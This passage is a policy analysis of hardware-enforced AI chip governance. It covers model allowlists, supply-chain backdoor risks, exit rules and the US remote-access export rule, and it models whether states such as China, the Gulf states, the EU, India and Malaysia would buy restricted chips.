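Shared signatures control only official changes. Someone who had hidden a function in the chip at the factory would not need a signature to use it, and a buyer cannot prove that no such function exists. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from governments than tampering with individual chips, because tampering is slow, while a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture affects a whole production run.

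The data centre for re-running samples has the same problem. Scher and Thiergart find that both sides would need to be confident that no supplier had added a vulnerability. They name the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, the memory maker Micron, and Intel. They cite open-source processors as a precedent for hardware that rivals could examine together, but these are far less powerful than commercial chips. Building a facility that both sides trusted might take years of collaboration.

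Slow chips are less of a problem for checking than for ordinary work. A facility that repeats 0.3% of a training run can use them, and Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor only about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Open-source hardware is therefore a realistic option for the guarantee processor and perhaps for the checking facility, but it can't yet realistically replace the accelerators that a buyer wants to use.

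Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) recommended open-source designs for the small component of a chip that checks its firmware at startup. Google's OpenTitan project had already produced such a design, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to use another, called Caliptra. The paper did not solve the wider problem of sabotage in the supply chain.

Aarne and Petrie propose that international observers watch production and test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production and the tests always recognised them, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63%. With 100 altered devices, it would be about 10%. Sampling could therefore discourage large-scale sabotage, but a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

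Two rival blocs could instead each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would act only when both processors gave the same answer. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor in its own processor to break the rules, and other countries could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie think the security parts might then add 10% to a chip's cost rather than 5%.

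However, if the device locks whenever the rival processors produce different results, either bloc could stop the chip by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A majority vote among three processors would prevent this, but the third would have to come from a supplier independent of both blocs.

None of this makes the accelerator itself trustworthy. A guarantee processor on the chip's only outside connection could block some messages meant to activate a hidden function, but it could not stop a function set to act on a particular date.

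### When a state leaves the agreement

A state that left a reporting agreement would stop reporting, and its chips would keep working. Other states would notice quickly and could drop their own limits, which protects buyers but could start a race. All the chips whose owners had been following the rules voluntarily would immediately be available for forbidden work.

Rules built into the chips would slow that race, because the departing state's existing chips would still obey them. Aarne and Petrie nevertheless expect reporting agreements to be more stable. Their model has two rival blocs and gives staying in the agreement a value of 1. W is the value of winning an AI race, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Staying is the better choice if:

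W × (1 − c) × p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc should stay unless breaking away first gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%.

With reporting, the other bloc can respond as soon as it notices, so p stays fairly close to half. With built-in rules, a bloc that had secretly unlocked its own chips could race ahead while its rival's were still locked, so p would be higher. The result depends heavily on W, which nobody can measure, and the model leaves out small states that could not join the race.

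For a smaller buyer, the main question is who controls its chips after it leaves the shared allowlist. Suppose one of the five states withdraws. If the others remove its key, foreign governments with which it no longer has an agreement will decide what its chips run. If it keeps its key, it will still have a vote on what the remaining members' chips run.

Departures also raise the share of remaining states that must agree to a change. If changes need three of five signatures and one state leaves, any three of the remaining four can still make them. If two leave and refuse to sign, the other three must all agree. If three leave, the last two can't make changes, and if permissions expire, even their own chips will stop. The members would need to replace departing signers while they still had enough signatures.

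The agreement could include an exit update, signed by every member at the start, that would switch a departing state's chips to reporting-only mode a year after it gave notice. That would give other states time to prepare and let the departing state avoid a sudden loss of service. But as with binding commitments, a government planning to break the agreement could wait out the notice period.

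## Would states buy chips whose permitted models a foreign party decides?

A state would probably buy such chips only if it could not get equally good ones without the restriction and thought it was unlikely to be cut off. China would almost certainly refuse them, and the Gulf states look the most likely to accept. No seller has yet offered a chip with a model allowlist, so the evidence comes from buyers who have accepted weaker conditions, mostly limits on where the chips are located and who may use them.

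### The US rule on remote access

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a 2009 US government opinion that export controls did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, closed most of the gap. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries elsewhere also count if their ultimate parent is in one of those places. Officials will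 decide applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold, as do about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Data centres that work together as one system are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites.

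The rule also covers chips that a foreign company already owns. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners or operators of data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That penalty affects later purchases, but installed chips would keep running.

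One exemption covers chips used for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. If ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents chips abroad to rank videos, the data centre may not need a licence, but it would need one if ByteDance used them to train a large chatbot. This is the closest current US rules come to a condition on workloads. The chip does not detect what the customer is doing, so the operator presumably has to find out.

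The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export rules, which gives their governments a reason to enforce an American rule at home. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the terms could still change.

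### Nvidia's own conditions

Nvidia has added conditions of its own. On 30 November it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds and promised to apply the remote access rule worldwide and keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It also asked Congress to give the rule a firmer basis in law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg saw this as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The move came a day before Jensen Huang, whom the board had just reinstated as chief executive, was due to face Congress.

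In early November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The condition applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Some providers were far from meeting it. A ByteDance subsidiary supplied 73% of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, a British neocloud (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). The B200 chips that ByteDance gained access to were in Norway, and 2,000 of them is about six times the new US threshold.

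Companies that resell Nvidia's chips went further after the rule took effect. CNBC, citing two people, reported that they told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies (relayed in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A cautious seller may find a complete ban easier to check than a threshold. Under such a ban, the buyer loses customers the US government would have allowed it to serve.

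The Information reported that Nvidia also requires neoclouds to hand over a list of their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. This is a commercial right, and nothing in the report suggests that Nvidia can switch off chips already in use. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published these terms.

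### How buyers have reacted

Malaysia is the clearest test so far, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the day before the US rule took effect that operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It also asked US officials to clarify the licensing terms and what services data centres could offer to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

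Malaysia had a lot to lose by refusing to comply. It attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and the rule puts projects that depend on Chinese demand at risk, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). Its compliance is therefore good evidence of how much it needs American chips, but weak evidence that it thinks the rule is fair.

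Sellers were affected too. The *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Thousands of B300s, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese customers, went up for sale, and Asian data centres began seeking American customers. The hourly rent for a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, to $7.19. Shares in the neoclouds Nebius and CoreWeave fell by 26.7% and 19.9% between 13 and 30 November, although the scandal at Nvidia may explain part of the fall.

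Companies may accept tracking to get access to chips. International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia, called the new requirements "another hurdle" and complained that they were "vilifying an entire region". But its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, if that helped customers get approval for chips.

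Buyers who accept a location check may still refuse an allowlist. An honest neocloud in Johor can report where its chips are and carry on with all its work. An allowlist would stop it from running some of the models it wanted, and it would have to worry about losing others later. Many of these companies also had little choice about Fleet Intelligence, so their use of it is weak evidence of what they would choose freely.

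US partners and allies protested the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, as did the industry, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It would have limited who could buy chips, but would not have let Washington choose which models ran on them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

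### A simple buying rule

A buyer can compare a restricted chip with its best alternative by putting both on one scale. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a chip that can run anything is worth 100 to a state over its working life. The models missing from the allowlist are worth 5, a cut-off would cost 200, and the best available alternative is worth 60. The cost of a cut-off is larger than the value of the chip because hospitals and offices that had come to rely on it would stop too. If p is the chance of a cut-off:

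value of the restricted chip = 100 − 5 − 200 × p

With a 5% chance of a cut-off, the restricted chip is worth 85, so the state buys it. With a 20% chance it is worth 55, and the state prefers the alternative. The decision changes where the two options are worth the same:

highest acceptable chance of a cut-off = (100 − 5 − 60) / 200 = 17.5%

Over a five-year life, that is about a 3.8% chance each year. A state could be close to refusing to buy even if it thought its supplier's government was very unlikely to act in any given year.

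| Change to the example | Highest acceptable chance of a cut-off |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5% |
| The best alternative improves from 60 to 80 | 7.5% |
| The excluded models are worth 25 instead of 5 | 7.5% |
| A fallback halves the cost of a cut-off to 100 | 35% |
| The state has no alternative | 47.5% |

The example assumes that the state cannot buy the same chip without the restriction. If it could, its best alternative would be worth nearly 100, and it would accept the allowlist only if the restricted chip were much cheaper. Without a large discount, chips with an allowlist would therefore sell only if the exporting government withheld unrestricted chips or the buyer had agreed to the restriction for another reason, such as a treaty. A smaller discount could still decide a close case. At a 20% chance of a cut-off, a saving worth more than 5 would lead the state to buy the restricted chip.

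The uses these chips rule out could realistically be worth a lot to any state that wants to train its own models. Training changes the weights at every step, so a half-trained model would never match an approved hash. Unless the controlling party approved training runs separately or left some chips outside the system, the state would be buying chips that could only run other people's finished models.

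The state can also buy both kinds of chip. Suppose it fills three quarters of its data centres with restricted chips and the rest with the alternative, which runs its essential services, so that a cut-off costs 80 instead of 200. At a 20% chance of a cut-off, the combination is worth:

0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 60 − 0.2 × 80 = about 70

That is better than buying only restricted chips (55) or only the alternative (60). Worried buyers therefore have good reason to split their orders, as long as they can get enough of the alternative for their most important services.

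Private companies will often accept restrictions that their governments would refuse. If a neocloud would lose 100 in business from a cut-off, and the chance of a cut-off is 20%, the restricted chip is still worth 75 to the company, so it buys the chip. A cut-off would also do 100 of damage to the hospitals and ministries that rent from the neocloud, but the company doesn't count that loss. A government that wants it counted would have to regulate what its companies buy, as China did when it discouraged firms from using the H20.

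### Huawei and the supply of alternatives

Huawei sells the most serious alternative to American AI chips, but it cannot make many. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the US export-control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. FDD Action cites an estimate that the best US chips are about five times as powerful. If that is right, those 600,000 chips would match about 120,000 of the best US chips in raw computing power, few enough to fit in a single large American data centre.

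Chinese companies would buy most of those chips anyway. In late 2025, Beijing barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, so those data centres had to use domestic ones. Some Chinese buyers still pay very high prices for Nvidia's products. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that sellers there were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with banned B300 chips, five to six times the US price. These prices come from a small grey market, but they suggest that some buyers consider Huawei's chips a poor substitute.

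Part of the reason is that much of the world's AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes time and skilled staff. A health ministry with 500 chips has far fewer chips to spread that expense over than a large Chinese internet company with many thousands.

Huawei's known attempts to sell AI chips abroad have been small. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered a few thousand units of an older chip to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a sale. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, and withdrew the announcement the next day. Huawei said at the time that it had not sold any of those chips in Malaysia.

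US policy also makes Huawei's chips riskier to own. In May 2025 the export-control bureau warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A bank in Bangkok that bought them might lose its American suppliers. Buyers of Chinese chips also depend on Beijing for updates and spare parts. The 60 in the example has to account for both risks.

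Switching from Nvidia to another American company would not avoid the US rules, because they cover chips by performance, not brand. AMD's and Google's most powerful chips would need the same licences. Developing a chip at home has also become harder. Most countries have no factory that can make advanced chips, so their designers depend on manufacturers abroad. The November rule gives those manufacturers fewer ways to show that a chip designed in a country subject to licensing does not itself need a licence. An Indonesian start-up with a good design might therefore struggle to get it made.

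### China

China has the strongest reasons to refuse. Its government regards the United States as a rival that has already cut off chip supplies once, so it would assume a high chance of another cut-off. If it put that chance at 40%, the restricted chip in the example would be worth 15. A US body would also decide whether China's own leading models could run, and excluding them would reduce the chip's value to China by far more than 5.

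Chinese companies might choose differently if their government let them. ByteDance and its rivals rent American chips abroad, where the US government already has some say over their access. For work that a company can pause, such as a training run, the loss from a cut-off might be 50 instead of 200. With the same 40% chance of a cut-off, the chip would be worth 75, enough to justify buying it if the controlling party allowed the training. Beijing's willingness to admit limited numbers of H200s for training fits this pattern, although those chips had no allowlist.

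China's foreign ministry has given little sign that Beijing would negotiate over such terms. When reporters asked about Nvidia's reported 51% condition, a spokeswoman said she was not aware of it and called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment". China threatened countermeasures after the remote access rule.

### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, and both want to become centres of AI computing. But they depend on imported chips, and they have already accepted substantial conditions to get them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. By the rough comparison above, the combined maximum of 70,000 chips is equivalent to more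 than half of Huawei's planned 2026 output of its leading chip.

G42's chief executive said in 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. This made G42 a more acceptable customer to Washington but left it with fewer alternative suppliers.

An allowlist would test this relationship in a way that reporting does not. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute develops the Falcon family of models, and Humain offers an Arabic model called ALLaM. If the list permanently included those models and new versions were approved quickly, the Gulf states would lose little and might well accept. If each version had to wait for Washington's approval, the restriction would defeat the purpose of buying the chips. Both governments, unlike most buyers, have enough money and influence to insist on better terms.

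### The European Union

European leaders talk about digital sovereignty more than almost anyone, yet the European Union said in a joint statement of August 2025 that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of US AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the chips from leaking to "destinations of concern".

Sovereignty influences European purchases of cloud services more than purchases of AI accelerators. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a €180 million tender for sovereign cloud services, scoring bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law and foreign suppliers. A provider whose chips needed a foreign body's signature for every model would probably score badly. The Commission can be more demanding about cloud services than about accelerators because Europe has its own cloud companies,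 but no European company makes an accelerator that competes with Nvidia's.

Europe depends on American chips. JUPITER, its most powerful supercomputer when it opened in Germany in 2025, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The European Union distrusts Huawei, so suppose its best alternative is worth only 40. It would then accept up to a 27.5% chance of being cut off, so it could buy the chips despite considerable doubt about Washington. This suggests that the EU would buy restricted chips reluctantly and keep European or unrestricted ones for its most sensitive work.

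The law may be a bigger obstacle than the risk of a cut-off. The European Union has its own legislation on AI models, passed by an elected parliament. Under a US allowlist, Mistral, the leading French developer, would need American approval to serve French ministries on French chips, even if European regulators had permitted its models. European governments could accept a common list much more easily if their own regulators helped write it.

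### India and Southeast Asia

India strongly values its independence but has few alternatives to American chips, because it distrusts China too much to depend on Huawei and has no competitive AI chip of its own. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, had assembled more than 38,000 GPUs by late 2025 for researchers and start-ups to rent at subsidised prices. The programme also pays companies such as Sarvam AI to build models for Indian languages. An allowlist that delayed those models would undermine a main purpose of buying the chips. In February 2026, India and the United States nevertheless said in a joint statement that they would increase trade in technology, including GPUs.

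India has bought a computer with restrictions on its use before. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell it a powerful Cray supercomputer, partly because it feared the machine would help with nuclear weapons. It offered a weaker model for weather forecasting, with limits on how India could use it. India accepted, but in 1988 it also founded a centre to build its own supercomputers, which completed the first in 1991. That history suggests India might accept restricted AI chips for some purposes and put more money into replacing them. Replacing the chips would be much harder than building that supercomputer, which Indian engineers could do by connecting many ordinary processors bought abroad.

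Malaysia's position is more commercial because many of its data centres serve foreign customers. Their owners care more about which models their tenants want than about which models Malaysian ministries want to run, so an allowlist that satisfied American tenants might cost them little. The November rule offers a rough comparison. Rents for B300s fell only about 7% in the first weeks as owners looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones, though losing the Chinese customers could have been disastrous. Rents may fall further after 17 February, when existing contracts need licences.

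Malaysia is also trying to do some of the checking itself. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for anyone who exports or trans-ships American AI chips. In November 2026 it was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Under such a law, Malaysia would carry out the inspections and Washington would get some of the assurance it wants. The law would not help with an allowlist, because Malaysian inspectors could confirm which models were running but would have no say in which were approved.

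### Do restrictions help Huawei or open markets?

Nvidia has long warned that tight controls would push buyers towards Chinese technology, while supporters of hardware checks argue that the checks would let the United States sell to more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the United States as committed both to the worldwide adoption of American technology and to stopping rivals from exploiting it.

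The two claims start from different assumptions about what Washington would do without an allowlist. If it would sell a country ordinary chips, adding an allowlist reduces their value in the example from 100 to 85, even at a low chance of cut-off. This makes the Chinese alternative relatively more attractive and can lose customers. If Washington would refuse to sell, allowing sales with an allowlist raises the value of the best chip the country can get from 60 to 85, which can win customers.

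The Gulf approvals support the case for verification, since US officials released the chips on security and reporting conditions. But the two governments had also promised large investments in the United States, so Washington might have approved the sales anyway. In Southeast Asia, by contrast, the new rules at first stopped shipments, and even companies with a clean record faced more paperwork. Commerce may approve many of the licences, in which case better records from Fleet Intelligence could help restart the trade.

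Evidence that restrictions drive buyers to Huawei comes almost entirely from China, whose government wanted to support domestic suppliers in any case. No large shift to Huawei has appeared elsewhere, largely because Huawei is short of chips, so the lack of a shift now is weak evidence about 2030. If Huawei's chips improved enough to raise the value of the alternative in the example from 60 to 80, the highest acceptable chance of a cut-off would fall from 17.5% to 7.5%, and buyers who had accepted the restriction might switch when they next replaced their chips.

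Financial forecasts should not decide the question either. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that the remote access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Much of that loss would come from Chinese demand that the rule is meant to exclude. The loss would support the first claim only if the lost customers bought Huawei's chips instead, and Huawei could not supply that many.

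### If every supplier imposed the same rules

If Huawei's chips enforce the same list as Nvidia's, they block the same models and carry their own risk of cut-off, so a state can't avoid these problems by switching to them. It has to compare the restricted chip with the older chips it already owns. It would tolerate up to a 32.5% chance of cut-off if those older chips are worth 30, and up to 47.5% if it has none.

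More states would therefore buy, but their purchases would be weaker evidence of consent. A ministry that accepts an allowlist because no other chip exists has not decided that the allowlist is reasonable. Its government would also have more reason to spend heavily on developing its own chip, even if the result were poor.

A joint restriction would require the United States and China to agree, and to keep to the agreement even though each could gain by cheating. If only one of them sold unrestricted chips, it could attract every customer that disliked the list of permitted models. The restriction would also take years to have its full effect, because millions of unrestricted accelerators are already in use. Their owners would keep them running longer, and their resale price would probably rise.

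Washington and Beijing might instead impose different lists of permitted models. A state that bought chips from both could then run any model on either list, and if one supplier cut it off, the other's chips would still work. Separate lists would be better for the buyer than a single common list, but they would be almost useless for stopping a dangerous model that either government had approved.

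### If the buyer shared control

Shared control would make the chips more attractive mainly by lowering the chance of a cut-off. Suppose the state in the example expects a 20% chance of a cut-off under a single foreign controller, but 8% if several governments have to agree. The chip's value then rises from 55 to 79, and the state buys it. A guarantee that the state's own public models would stay approved would raise the value further, because the list would exclude less.

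The benefit to a state depends on whether it gets a vote it can use. India and the European Union are large enough to demand a signing key or a place on the approving body. The Gulf states might offer investment in return for either. Malaysia could probably expect at most a share of a regional vote, and the neighbours sharing that vote might not defend its interests because they compete with it for data centres.

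A state that could only report on its own chips, as under Malaysia's proposed law, would have a lesser role. It could keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres and learn of problems before the US government did. But if the approving body rejected a Malay-language model, the state's only influence would be the threat to stop cooperating, and a country that depends on American chips would hurt itself by carrying out that threat.
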